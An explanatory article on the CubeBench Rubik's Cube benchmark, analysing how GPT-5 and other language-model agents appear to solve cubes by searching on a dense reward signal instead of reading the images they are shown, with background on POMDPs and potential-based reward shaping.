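# Language-model puzzle agents that follow a reward signal and ignore what they are shown

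## What a puzzle agent sees, does and is told

When given a picture of a puzzle and a number that rises as they near the solution, some language-model agents use only the number to choose their moves. They try a move, keep it if the number rises and undo it if it does not. They may solve the puzzle this way.

A language-model agent is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, connected to tools. The model writes a command or a short program, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the output as text or an image. Puzzles are convenient tests for such agents because their rules are exact and a program can check the answer. The clearest recorded case of an agent ignoring the image it was shown is a GPT-5 run on a Rubik's Cube, reported in a December 2025 paper. The other direct evidence comes from small experiments on models from the same year.

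### States, observations and rewards

The state of a puzzle is its full configuration at a given moment. An observation is what the environment (the puzzle and the software that runs it) shows the agent about that state, such as an image or a string of symbols. An action changes the state or the agent's view of it. A reward signal is a number that the environment returns after an action while the agent is working.

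Researchers usually describe these parts as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state when the agent takes an action in a given state. In a puzzle with fixed rules, only one next state is possible. R is the reward function, Ω is the set of possible observations, and O maps each state to the observation that the agent receives. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that several states can produce the same observation, so one observation may not be enough to identify the state. The agent needs a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. Under partial observation, a good policy generally has to use earlier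 observations as well as the latest one.

An example puzzle is a box with three switches, each up or down, that is solved when all three are up. It has eight states and three actions, one flip per switch. A small window shows only the first switch, so there are two possible observations, each of which fits four states. The reward is the change in the number of switches that are up. From the state (up, down, down), the agent flips the second switch. The window does not change, but the reward is +1, so the agent can learn from this move that the second switch is now up only if it attends to the reward.

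In the formalism, R defines the goal, but whether the agent sees the value of R after each action is a separate design decision. If it does, the value is a second source of information about the state, and in the switch box it is the better of the two. Its usefulness depends largely on how often it provides new information. The reward just described is dense, meaning that it comes after every action and measures progress. A sparse reward for the same box would be 1 when all three switches are up and 0 otherwise, so flipping the second switch would have given the agent no useful information.

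### A number to read and a number to train on

"Reward" also has an older meaning in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores what a model does, and an algorithm uses this score, called a training reward, to adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of Rubik's Cube tasks for language-model agents, used both kinds of reward.

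As a baseline they trained a small neural network, five layers of 256 units, with an algorithm called REINFORCE. It makes an action more or less probable according to the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …, with γ = 0.99.

Practice ranged from 40,000 time steps on the easiest cubes to 320,000 on cubes four moves from solved, all before the test. The language models had no such practice in these experiments. For them, the function that turns a face of the cube returned the reward as a number. The reward did not change their weights, but a model, or a program it had written, could read and compare these numbers.

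So an agent that uses the reward to guide its search in CubeBench devises that procedure during the run and has not learned it from that reward. CubeBench contains no evidence about what OpenAI's own training rewarded in GPT-5.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a method that succeeds on a test without the ability the test was built to measure. The idea became familiar through image classifiers. If nearly every photograph of a cow in a collection has grass in the background, a network that has learned to detect grass will label most of the cows correctly. Tests that use photographs from the same collection will miss this shortcut, which a photograph of a cow on a beach would expose.

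*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarizes the research behind this example: networks that can classify correctly using an easy feature tend to learn it and neglect the object's own features, so they can label the same object differently in new surroundings. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues traced the phenomenon across several fields of deep learning and explained why it arises. Lapuschkin and colleagues, in a 2019 work also cited in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, attributed it to the field's usual use of unsuitable performance measures.

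A puzzle agent writes its method during the test, whereas the classifier learns to rely on grass in training. The agent's method is much easier to spot because it is written out in English and in code. The experimenters also supply the reward deliberately, unlike the grass, which is an accident of the data, and no rule forbids using it. Whether searching by the reward counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what a solved puzzle is meant to show. The method is fair if the claim is that the agent can restore a cube when it gets feedback, but it is a shortcut if the claim is that the agent can reason in three dimensions from an image.

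### The cube and its four views

Gao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, Princeton and several other universities, built *CubeBench* to test spatial reasoning, tracking of a state over many moves, and exploration when only part of the state is visible. The paper later appeared as a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, with "Spatial Reasoning" in its title changed to "Physical Intelligence". The similarly named *Cube Bench* (2025) is a separate benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions about lightly scrambled cubes.

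The state of the cube is the colour of each of its 54 stickers. The cube can reach about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, far too many to search blindly. Each turn rearranges the stickers in a fixed way, and the reverse turn puts them back.

An agent sees this state in one of four forms, which Gao and colleagues group into three tiers. In the first tier, it receives a string of 54 letters, one per sticker (W for white, R for red and so on), listed face by face in the order front, back, left, right, up, down. A solved cube is written as nine R's, then nine G's, and so on through B, Y, O and W. Because the string fully specifies the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

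In the second tier the agent receives an image of the cube unfolded into a flat map. All 54 stickers are visible, but the agent has to identify the colours and then work out which edges of the map meet when it folds up.

Only the third tier is partially observable in the strict sense. The face view is an image of a single face, with nine of the cube's 54 stickers. The vertex view shows the three faces that meet at a corner, with 27 stickers drawn at a slant. To know the whole cube, an agent would have to correctly combine all six face views or two vertex views from opposite corners. The run in which GPT-5 did not use its image was in the vertex view.

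### Moves, tools and steps

The agent can make twelve moves, each a 90-degree turn of one face. In standard notation, F, B, L, R, U and D stand for clockwise turns of the front, back, left, right, upper and lower faces, and a prime, as in F′, marks an anticlockwise turn. A half turn takes two moves.

The basic agent has three tools. The function make_move carries out one quarter turn and returns the reward. The function get_observation returns the string or the image, depending on the tier. In the third tier, apply_view_transformation shifts the viewpoint up, down, left or right without changing the cube. The agent can therefore make any number of moves, and receive the reward for each, without calling get_observation.

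Two other versions of the agent add a solver, a program that takes a complete description of a cube and returns a short sequence of moves that solves it. With the standard solver, the agent must first rewrite the cube's state in the solver's format, which lists the faces in a different order. The ideal solver does this conversion itself. Gao and colleagues added both to remove planning from the task and test whether an agent could still supply a correct description of the cube.

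In each step, the model writes a thought and then a piece of code, and receives whatever the code prints. This cycle follows the ReAct scheme of Yao and colleagues (2022). The CubeBench paper calls the printed result an "observation", a slightly unfortunate name because the result need not include any view of the cube. A run can last at most 20 steps and 30 minutes.

An agent is limited to twenty steps, but it can make many moves in each one, because its code can contain loops and CubeBench doesn't limit the number of moves a loop makes. On short tasks with the full string and no reward, GPT-5 averaged 85,869 calls to make_move in the runs that ended normally, while xAI's Grok-4 averaged fewer than four. Running time can still limit the number of moves. In some of the published traces (the records of an agent's thoughts, code and results), the Python interpreter killed a program that had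 run for too long.

Code also makes rewards easier to use than images. A program can add up and compare rewards directly, but it can't use an image until the model or another program has turned the pixels into colours and positions.

### What the reward reports

Whether a run counts as a success depends on a sparse reward, 1 when the cube reaches its solved state and 0 for every other move. The dense rewards are optional extras. Each of them rests on a progress score φ, a function of the state, and returns the change that a move makes in it:

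R_t = φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)

where s_t is the state before the move and s_{t+1} the state after it. Gao and colleagues tried three versions of φ:

- The sticker score counts the stickers that are in their correct places. It runs from 9 for a highly scrambled cube to 54 for a solved one.
- The face score counts the faces on which all nine stickers are correct.
- The heuristic score follows a method that many beginners learn, which solves the cube layer by layer in seven stages: the bottom cross, the bottom corners, the edges of the middle layer, the top cross, the placing of the top edges, the placing of the top corners, and finally their orientation. The score is the number of the highest stage that the cube has completed, from 0 to 7.

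A single turn shows how the two scores differ. Turning the front face of a solved cube by 90 degrees keeps its nine stickers on the front but moves the twelve stickers around its rim to neighbouring faces, where their colour is wrong. The sticker score drops from 54 to 42, which gives a reward of −12, and turning the face back gives +12. The face score drops from 6 to 2, because only the front and back are still uniform, so the same two moves give −4 and +4.

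The heuristic score is the most abstract of the three. It has only eight possible values for 4.3 × 10¹⁹ cube configurations, so many very different configurations share a score, and a move can change the cube a great deal while the reward stays at zero.

In the default condition, make_move returns zero after every move, and the agent can learn about the cube only by calling get_observation. This condition is the baseline for judging what the dense rewards add.

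### How hard the tasks are

Gao and colleagues grade each scrambled cube by its depth, the smallest number of moves that solves it. To certify a cube at depth d, they use a solver that finds provably shortest solutions and confirm that the cube has a solution of length d but none of length d − 1. Short tasks have depths 1, 2, 3 and 4, and long tasks have depths 8, 12, 16 and 20. Twelve moves are available at every turn, so the number of possible move sequences rises from 20,736 at the depth of the deepest short tasks to about 430 million at the depth of the shallowest long tasks.

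A cube's listed depth may not match the number of moves an agent needs to solve it. The paper describes its solvers using a count in which a half turn is one move and any cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The agents can make only quarter turns, so if the depths use the same count, a cube at depth 3 could take an agent up to six calls to make_move. The appendix also lists a GPT-5 run at depth 8 but describes a four-move sequence as solving the cube. The printed trace begins at the third step, so earlier moves may explain the difference.

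Each of the eight depths has five starting states, and each state appears in all four views, which makes 160 runs per model. Completing all 160 with GPT-5 used 59.3 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and cost about $153, which may help explain why the samples are so small. A model's pass rate on short tasks in any one view is based on only 20 cubes, so solving one more or one fewer changes it by five percentage points.

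## Why the reward alone can be enough

An agent can solve a puzzle it cannot see if it can find out whether each possible move would help or hurt. CubeBench's dense rewards provide this information because each one is a change in the same progress score, and an agent can add these changes up or cancel them.

### Adding rewards and undoing moves

Suppose an agent makes n moves and passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_n. Its rewards add up to

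[φ(s_1) − φ(s_0)] + [φ(s_2) − φ(s_1)] + … + [φ(s_n) − φ(s_{n−1})] = φ(s_n) − φ(s_0).

When the rewards are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last scores remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The total reward depends on where the agent starts and ends but not on its route. If a turn gives a reward of +6, the reverse turn gives −6 and puts the cube back as it was.

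The agent can compare the score of the current state with that of a neighbouring state by making a turn, noting the reward and undoing the turn. Doing this for all twelve turns takes 24 moves and ranks all twelve neighbours. For a longer sequence, the sum of the rewards gives the difference in score between the final state and the starting state.

GPT-5 used this method in the recorded vertex-view run, where it had the heuristic reward and a cube listed at depth 3. It planned to search by the reward and look at the cube only at the end, and it wrote a program that tried sequences of up to three moves and undid the failures. In all, it called make_move 4,467 times to apply three turns. Trying all single turns, then all pairs, then all triples takes 24 + 312 + 3,768 = 4,104 moves, including the undoing. By then, the agent has either found an improvement or established that none exists within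 three moves.

For example, scrambling a solved cube with the turns F, R and U lowers the sticker score from 54 to 42, then 32, then 26. The solution is U′, R′, F′, and its rewards are +6, +10 and +12, which add up to the 28 points lost. An agent could find this solution without seeing any sticker colours by trying every sequence of up to three turns and picking the one with the largest total reward, because only the solved cube scores 54.

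The summed rewards give the agent only the change in score since the start. On the heuristic score, a total gain of 6 could be a rise from 1 to 7, which means the cube is solved, or from 0 to 6, which means it is not. GPT-5's program stopped searching when the gain reached 6, and only then requested the image.

With the sticker score, the agent could tell whether the cube is solved without an image. Turning a face moves only the twelve stickers that border it onto different faces, so a reward of −12 means that all twelve were correct before the turn. Every sticker except the six fixed centres borders some face. If the agent turns each of the six faces once, undoing each turn before the next, and receives −12 every time, the cube is solved.

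### What the reward adds to the image

The environment computes φ from all 54 stickers, but a vertex view shows only 27. A view of the upper, front and right faces completely hides one corner piece and three edge pieces where the back, left and lower faces meet. If those three edges trade places in a cycle, with each sticker landing on a face of the wrong colour, the image still looks like a solved cube, but the sticker score is 48. A trial turn of the back face also can't return −12, as it would on a solved cube, because two of its rim stickers are already wrong.

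Standard methods for partially observable problems maintain a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and update it from actions and observations but not from rewards. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argued that rewards can also help identify the hidden state. On several standard problems, updating the belief from rewards as well could lead to faster planning and better solutions.

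Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, object to treating rewards this way because rewards in a POMDP exist to rank behaviours by how well they solve the task, and are often available in training but not in deployment. An agent that sees its rewards can use them to infer the hidden state, which the usual formulation does not generally allow. A vertex-view task with a dense reward is therefore less partially observable than it would be from the image alone.

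Each reward still contains less than four bits of information, because a change in the heuristic score has at most 15 possible values, from −7 to +7. Picking out one of the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states takes about 65 bits, so the agent can learn from one reward whether a move helped but not what the cube looks like.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Rewards of this form have a long history in reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied when a designer can add an extra reward to a task without changing which policies are best. The extra reward is safe if it has the form

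F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, called the potential, is a function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Policies that are good under the modified reward are then also good under the original one, as Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, explains. With γ = 1 and Φ = φ, F is exactly CubeBench's dense reward.

The guarantee comes from the telescoping sum. Shaping leaves the total reward around a loop unchanged, and *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) identifies this as the original motivation for the method. If a designer rewarded increases in the sticker score but ignored decreases, an agent could turn one face of a solved cube back and forth forever, collecting +12 on every second move. With CubeBench's reward, the same loop earns nothing. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known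 "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack this telescoping form. They also showed how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals, and the sticker and heuristic scores are rough examples of each.

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how easily an agent can find it. A potential that is zero everywhere satisfies the theorem but gives the agent no guidance. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), which applies shaping to an agent searching for the source of a smell, explains that a designer has to make an inspired guess at a potential resembling the true value of each state. The theorem also does not imply that all other kinds of reward are useless, although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people sometimes interpret it that way.

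A time limit can also break the guarantee. Suppose a cube starts with 26 correct stickers and the agent has two plans. Plan A solves the cube half the time and otherwise returns it to its starting state. Plan B never solves it but always ends with 51 correct stickers. If solving the cube earns 1 point, plan A averages 0.5 on that reward alone and plan B earns 0. With the shaping reward added, plan A averages 0.5 × (1 + 28) = 14.5 and plan B earns 25. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes how to fix this by setting the potential to zero at the last time step. Both plans then receive the same shaping total, −26, so plan A scores higher again.

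The theorem also treats the reward only as an incentive, which matters most when an agent can't see the whole cube. The olfactory study extends shaping to POMDPs with a potential that depends on the agent's belief. The agent can calculate its own belief, so it learns nothing new from such a reward. CubeBench's φ depends on the true state, part of which is hidden, and the agent sees the resulting reward. This makes new policies possible, including ones that work without the image. The theorem doesn't cover this change, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent will need its observations.

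### How many moves a search takes

At small depths an agent doesn't even need a progress score. There are 12 sequences of one quarter turn, 144 of two, 1,728 of three and 20,736 of four, or 22,620 in total. A depth-first search extends each sequence one turn at a time and backs up when it reaches four turns. It makes one move and later undoes it for each sequence, so the full search takes 45,240 moves. GPT-5 averaged about twice as many on short tasks with the full string and no reward.

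A signal that reported only "solved" or "unsolved" would therefore be enough for any cube within four quarter turns. CubeBench has no condition in which make_move returns only this signal.

It is unclear how the benchmark counts depth, but the conclusion also holds if a half turn counts as one move, as in *God's Number is 20*. There are then 18 possible moves at each point, six of which take two calls to make_move. Searching four moves deep takes 296,400 calls, including the calls that undo moves. GPT-5 averaged more than that, 438,194, on the long tasks with the full string and no reward.

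Many move sequences lead to the same position. For instance, turning the front face and then the back gives the same result as turning them in the opposite order. *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* (Rokicki and Davidson, 2014) lists the number of distinct positions at each distance from the solved cube. The same counts apply from any starting position, so they show how many states a blind search would have to visit. The table compares them with the number of moves a simple search needs.

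| Quarter turns | Distinct positions at exactly this distance | Moves to try every sequence up to this length and undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 114 | 312 |
| 3 | 1,068 | 3,768 |
| 4 | 10,011 | 45,240 |
| 8 | 76,843,595 | 938,141,880 |

At depth 8, the simple search would have to make about 520,000 moves a second to finish within CubeBench's 30-minute limit. An agent that knows the rules can work out which sequences reach the same position and skip the repeats, again without looking, but it would still have about 86 million positions to visit. Even if every move reached a new one, GPT-5's average of 438,194 moves would cover only about 0.5% of them. Depth 12 alone has about 584 billion positions.

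### When the score misleads

A good enough progress score would overcome the problem of depth. Rokicki and Davidson proved that 26 quarter turns are enough to solve any cube. Each quarter turn changes a cube's distance from solved by exactly one, because it always switches the cube between "even" and "odd" positions. If φ were the negative of that distance, every unsolved cube would have at least one turn that returned +1. At worst, an agent would try and undo eleven wrong turns before making the right one, for a total of 23 moves. It would repeat this at most 26 times, so it could solve any cube in at most 598 moves without seeing it.

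CubeBench's scores are much cruder. For example, after the F, R, U scramble, no face is uniform and no single turn makes one uniform, so all twelve turns return zero on the face score. An agent can get off this small plateau by looking two moves ahead, since U′ followed by R′ returns +2.

Single turns do change the sticker score here, but following it can lead the agent away from the solution. U′ and R′ tie for the best reward, +6. U′ begins the solution, but R′ leaves the cube four moves from solved instead of three. The turn with the best reward after R′ is F′, at +5, which brings the score from its original 26 to 37 but leaves the cube five moves from solved. An agent that compares all triples before committing avoids this mistake, but one that takes the first improvement it finds may not.

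Plateaus get wider further from the solution. The last stages of the beginner's method use fixed sequences that disturb finished layers and then restore them. One of these, Sune, takes eight quarter turns. The heuristic score may drop at the start of such a sequence and recover only at the end, so a search that looks three moves ahead stops before the score recovers. GPT-5 reached a plateau on this score in another recorded run, on a cube listed at depth 3. None of the three models that Gao and colleagues tested with dense rewards solved a cube at depth 8 or beyond.

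Reward-only search also depends on being able to undo a move. In a puzzle where the player can push boxes but not pull them, one trial push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. If the agent can restart the puzzle, it can replay its earlier moves, but each trial then takes as many moves as the path is long. If the puzzle includes chance events, reversing a move may not lead back to the same state.

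### What a look is worth

The value of looking is the difference between the best result an agent can achieve with its observations and the best it can achieve without them. If a solved puzzle is worth 1 and each move costs c, a policy π scores

J(π) = P(solved) − c × (expected number of moves),

and the value of looking is

V = max J(π) over policies that may use observations and rewards − max J(π) over policies that may use rewards only.

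When looking carries no penalty, V can't be negative, because the agent can choose not to look. CubeBench has no such penalty (c = 0). If reward-only search is certain to solve a cube within the limits, it scores 1, the maximum, so V is zero even for an agent that sees the cube perfectly.

A penalty c for each move changes the result. Suppose the agent knows the cube is one quarter turn from solved, c = 0.05, and the signal indicates only whether the cube is solved. One vertex view identifies the turn, since each of the twelve possible turns leaves a different pattern on the visible faces. An agent that reads the image correctly needs one move and scores 0.95.

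Without the image, the agent tries the twelve turns in some order and undoes each failure. If the right turn is the k-th one it tries, it makes 2k − 1 moves. It makes 12 moves on average, so its expected score is 1 − 12 × 0.05 = 0.40. An agent that uses the image can make the right turn first and score 0.95, so the value of looking is 0.55.

The dense sticker reward narrows this gap because wrong turns also give the agent information. Turning the misplaced face in the wrong direction returns 0, turning the opposite face returns −12, and turning any neighbouring face returns −10. An agent that uses these numbers to choose its next trial can solve the cube in 5 moves on average, for a score of 0.75. The value of looking is then at most 0.20. It can't fall to zero, because the first turn is right only one time in twelve and a wrong one adds at least two more moves, so no reward-only policy can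 average fewer than about 2.8.

If a wrong turn jammed the cube permanently, looking at the image would help even with free moves. The agent would succeed one time in twelve without the image and every time with it, so V would be 11/12. If the agent can read the state and plan from it, V can be as high as 1 on a wide plateau, because reward-only search may never reach the solution.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a related 2025 idea that divides the value of the agent's situation into the value of information it can still acquire and the value of its physical state given what it already knows. An extra reward helps when it encourages behaviour that increases these values. On a shallow cube with free moves, the image contains plenty of information, but none of it can improve the result.

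### Is weak vision a good reason not to look?

One explanation of GPT-5's behaviour is that it reads images badly, so relying on the reward was sensible. The reward is exact, while a misread sticker can ruin a plan. There is some evidence that its vision is weak, since GPT-5 solved none of the vertex-view cubes even when the ideal solver did the planning.

Weak vision alone does not justify ignoring an image, however. In the earlier example, the cube is one turn from solved and the signal reports only success. An agent whose reading of the image identifies the right turn with probability p can try that turn first and, if it fails, go through the other eleven. It needs 1 move if the reading was right and 13 on average if it was wrong, so the overall average is 13 − 12p. Searching without the image takes 12 moves on average. The image therefore helps whenever p is greater than 1/12, the rate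 of blind guessing. A poor reading does little harm here because the agent learns of the mistake from the reward after one move.

The case for not looking is stronger if each look carries a penalty. If the penalty equals m moves, looking is worthwhile only when p is greater than (1 + m)/12, so with a penalty of five moves, the reading must be right more than half the time. CubeBench has no such penalty, but looking does use up steps, because GPT-5 can read an image only after the step that requested it has ended.

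When moves carry no penalty and the cube is only a few moves from solved, even an agent with excellent vision would lose nothing by ignoring the image, so the behaviour can be reasonable even without weak vision. But GPT-5 would have needed to know that the cube was close to solved, or at least to expect the search to succeed. It could also have searched first and turned to the image if the search failed, which has little downside without a penalty on moves. In the run where the reward plateaued, it eventually stopped following the reward and planned from the observation, although that observation was a string rather than an image.

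The explanation also assumes that GPT-5 knew its vision was weak. But in the vertex-view run, it planned to use the final image to judge whether the cube was solved, which an agent that distrusted its reading of images would have little reason to do. The plan is equally consistent with an agent that weighed the image against the reward and decided the image was unnecessary, and with one that saw a number to maximize and wrote a familiar search program. The two would behave differently if moves were penalized, because only the first would look at the images more often as the penalty grew, but Gao and colleagues did not penalize moves.

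## Controlled comparisons on the Rubik's Cube

The vertex-view run is a single trace, which is not enough to tell how often GPT-5 ignored its image. Pass rates give a broader check, because CubeBench presented the same 20 cubes with short solutions in all four views, with and without a dense reward. An agent that searches only by the reward should do equally well in every view, while one that relies on its observations should do better in the views that are easier to read.

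### GPT-5 with and without a reward

The table shows the share of the 20 short cubes that GPT-5 solved without a solver. The last column is the difference between its scores on its best and worst views.

| Reward | String | Flat map | Face view | Vertex view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Sticker score | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Face score | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
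| Heuristic score | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Without a reward, GPT-5 solved 15 cubes from the string but only one from the vertex view. Under the same conditions, ten other models that accept images solved none from the vertex view.

With the sticker reward, GPT-5 solved 13, 11, 11 and 10 cubes in the four views. The gap between the string and the vertex view shrank by 11 cubes, from 14 to 3. Nine of those 11 came from better results in the vertex view and two from worse results on the string.

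Reward-only search would produce this near-equality, but the results with the other two rewards are less consistent with it. With the face reward, GPT-5 solved 17 cubes from the string and 8 from the vertex view. With the heuristic reward, it solved the most cubes in the face view (13) and the fewest in the vertex view (6). If it had ignored the image in both views, it should have solved about the same number in each.

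One possible reason is that the sticker score can take dozens of values, while the other two scores take at most eight. An agent with a coarse score reaches a plateau more often and then has to rely on what it can see, and a string helps it much more than a slanted image does. This explanation was devised after the fact to fit three rows of numbers, so it deserves only modest weight.

Similar pass rates can also come from different methods. Without a reward, Grok-4 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each solved 4 of the 20 cubes from the string, but Grok-4 averaged 3.75 moves and gpt-oss-120b averaged 115,585. The small trained network and GPT-5 each solved 15 cubes, but the network averaged about five moves and GPT-5 averaged 85,869. GPT-5 could likewise have reached similar totals in different views even if it combined the reward with a partial reading of the image in one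 view and ignored the observation in another.

Results for each cube would help to separate these possibilities, but the published tables give only totals. If GPT-5 ran much the same blind search in every view, it should have solved mostly the same cubes each time.

GPT-5 also scored lower than a thorough search using only the reward could. If the benchmark counts depth in quarter turns, trying every sequence of up to four turns would solve all 20 cubes, but GPT-5 never solved more than 13 with the sticker reward. It may have written programs that accept a short-term improvement without searching further ahead, as it did in the vertex-view run, and so moved away from a nearby solution.

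### Finding a solution and recognizing it

GPT-5's move counts without a reward help explain what the reward changed. On short tasks it averaged 85,869 moves with the string, 387 with the flat map, 162 in the face view and 8,773 in the vertex view. A program can compare the string with the solved state after every move, but to do the same with an image it first needs working code to extract the colours. The example configuration that Gao and colleagues released also stops a run after 200 images, which a program that checks the image after each move could reach quickly.

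The vertex-view average is surprisingly high, given that GPT-5 solved one cube in that condition. An appendix to the paper also reports each run's moves divided by the cube's depth. This ratio averages 8,379, almost the same as the average number of moves. If both averages cover the same runs, at least nine-tenths of GPT-5's vertex-view moves were on cubes at depth 1, one move from solved, because any move on a deeper cube counts at most half as much in the ratio.

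The test has only five cubes that are one quarter turn from solved, and a program can try all twelve quarter turns on one of them, undoing each one, in 24 moves. GPT-5 therefore probably had trouble recognizing the solved state from the image rather than reaching it. A dense reward removes much of that difficulty. For instance, the sticker score rises by 12 when the right turn solves the cube, and no other turn raises it.

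This also means that the reward may help partly by confirming success and only partly by guiding the search. A signal that showed only whether the cube was solved would separate the two effects, but CubeBench does not include one.

### When a solver does the planning

A low score in an image view could mean that GPT-5 misread the cube or that it failed to plan. In some runs, Gao and colleagues gave the agents a solver, so the agents only had to describe the cube correctly. These runs help separate the two causes. The next table shows how many cubes GPT-5 solved with no reward. In each cell, the first number is out of 20 short tasks and the second is out of 20 long ones.

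| Agent | String | Flat map | Face view | Vertex view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no solver | 15 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Standard solver | 19 and 19 | 13 and 14 | 20 and 19 | 0 and 0 |
| Ideal solver | 20 and 20 | 19 and 16 | 17 and 20 | 0 and 0 |

GPT-5 solved every cube with the ideal solver when it received the cube as a string, so it could operate the tool. It also did well with the flat map and the face view, where the stickers lie in regular grids and a program can sample the colour at each position. In the vertex view, it failed all 40 runs with the ideal solver and all 40 with the standard one, because the stickers were slanted and its attempts to extract the colours and put them in order did not work.

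With a reward and no solver, however, GPT-5 solved 6 to 10 of the 20 short cubes in the vertex view, depending on the reward. It very probably did not do this by rebuilding the whole cube from images and planning from the result, because it failed to rebuild the cube in all 80 attempts with a solver, so the reward must have supplied most of what it needed.

This is the strongest evidence in the study beyond the trace of the vertex-view run, but it is indirect. The solver needs all 54 stickers, while an agent can use far fewer on a cube a few moves from solved. If one face is off by a quarter turn, the agent only needs to notice which one. GPT-5 might have read a few stickers correctly, used them to choose which moves to try first, and relied on the reward to check those moves. Its single success without a reward suggests that such partial readings helped little on their own, but they could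 help more when combined with the reward.

The solver may also have changed what GPT-5 tried to do. An agent with a solver has a reason to spend its 20 steps building a description of the cube, while an agent without one may look for simple visual clues or start searching. The solver runs also had no dense reward, so the failed and successful runs differ in two ways.

The flat-map results also cast some doubt on the idea that GPT-5 followed the reward because it could not see. With the ideal solver, it solved 19 of the 20 short cubes from the map, so it could usually read all 54 stickers. Without a solver, it solved 15 of the 20 from the string. If the basic agent had turned the map into a string equally reliably and then searched as well as it did with the string, it would have solved about 0.95 × 0.75 = 71% of the cubes, but it solved 20%.

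GPT-5 could apparently read the map but often did not use it in a search. Limits on steps and time may explain some of the shortfall, since reading the map takes up part of a run. The rate rose to 55% with a sticker reward, but the solver experiment cannot show whether the image contributed in this case. The experiment rules out a full reading of the cube only in the vertex view.

### Models that gained little from the reward

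The same rewards helped Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 much less. The table pools the three image views and the three rewards, and includes only short tasks.

| Model | Images, no reward | Images, with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 of 60 | 89 of 180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 60 | 3 of 180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 60 | 11 of 180 |

Claude solved no cube from an image, even with the ideal solver. With that solver, Gemini solved cubes only from the flat map, and only a quarter of the short ones. Both models therefore had more to gain than the others from a reward signal that bypassed the image, but neither gained much. This suggests that weak vision alone is not enough to make an agent rely on the reward successfully.

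Gemini and Claude more likely differ in how they search. On short string tasks without a reward, Gemini averaged 181 moves and Claude 69, while looking up to three turns ahead from a single position takes 4,104 moves. The paper does not list move counts for the reward conditions, so this is a guess about those runs. But a reward is useful only to an agent that tests enough moves, keeps track of the results and undoes the failures.

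Claude's results also don't look much like reward-only search. With a reward, it solved 11 of 60 cubes (18%) from the string and 11 of 180 (6%) from images. An agent that used the reward alone would have had similar rates on both. Claude seems to have made better use of the reward when it could also read the state, although these numbers are small.

GPT-5 also sometimes did worse with a reward. On the string, it solved 15 cubes with no reward, 17 with the face reward, 13 with the sticker reward and 10 with the heuristic reward. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reward may conflict with a capable agent's own strategy, and they cite a trace in which GPT-5 made progress only after it stopped following the heuristic score.

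If that explanation is right, GPT-5 can ignore a readable string and follow a less useful number, and weak vision is not the cause. The pass rates alone are poor evidence for the explanation, because a difference at least as large as 15 against 10 would arise by chance about one time in five even if the reward had no effect.

### Long tasks

In 960 runs without a solver, 320 of them by GPT-5, none of the three models solved a long task, regardless of the reward or view they were given. The version of the paper that Gao and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 still reports a pass rate of zero on all long tasks.

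These failures are to be expected of reward-only search at such depths, but they don't distinguish it from other methods, since GPT-5 also failed every long task with the full string and no reward. With the ideal solver, it solved at least 80% of long tasks in every view except the vertex view, so planning was its main obstacle there. Gao and colleagues describe this as a failure of long-term planning, and the reward did not make up for it in this case.

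In one trace, GPT-5 solves a cube listed at depth 8 when given the string but no reward, which is hard to reconcile with the zero for that condition. The listed depth may be wrong, or the run may not belong to the main experiment. Either way, it is slightly unclear how the traces correspond to the tables.

### GPT-5 without loops

Gao and colleagues also tested how much GPT-5's results depended on writing programs. In the no-code version of the task, the agent can submit a list of preplanned moves but can't use loops or conditionals, so searching through thousands of sequences becomes impractical.

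GPT-5's pass rate on short tasks fell from 0.75 to 0.25, and the number of moves it made for every move in the shortest solution fell from about 27,000 to 73. Gpt-oss-120b had also searched heavily. Its pass rate fell from 0.20 to 0.00, and its move ratio fell from about 47,000 to 14. Grok-4 searched little in both versions, making about two moves for every move in the shortest solution, and its pass rate rose from 0.20 to 0.30.

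GPT-5's drop from 15 cubes to 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. It shows that most of its success on the string came from programmed search rather than from reasoning through the moves itself.

Unlike the reward runs, this experiment used the string and no dense reward. The programs could read the full state, and without a reward they had to read it to know when to stop, so GPT-5 was using its observations to search. The result makes reward-only search more plausible in the other runs because it shows that GPT-5 was inclined to search by program and able to do it. It provides no direct evidence about images.

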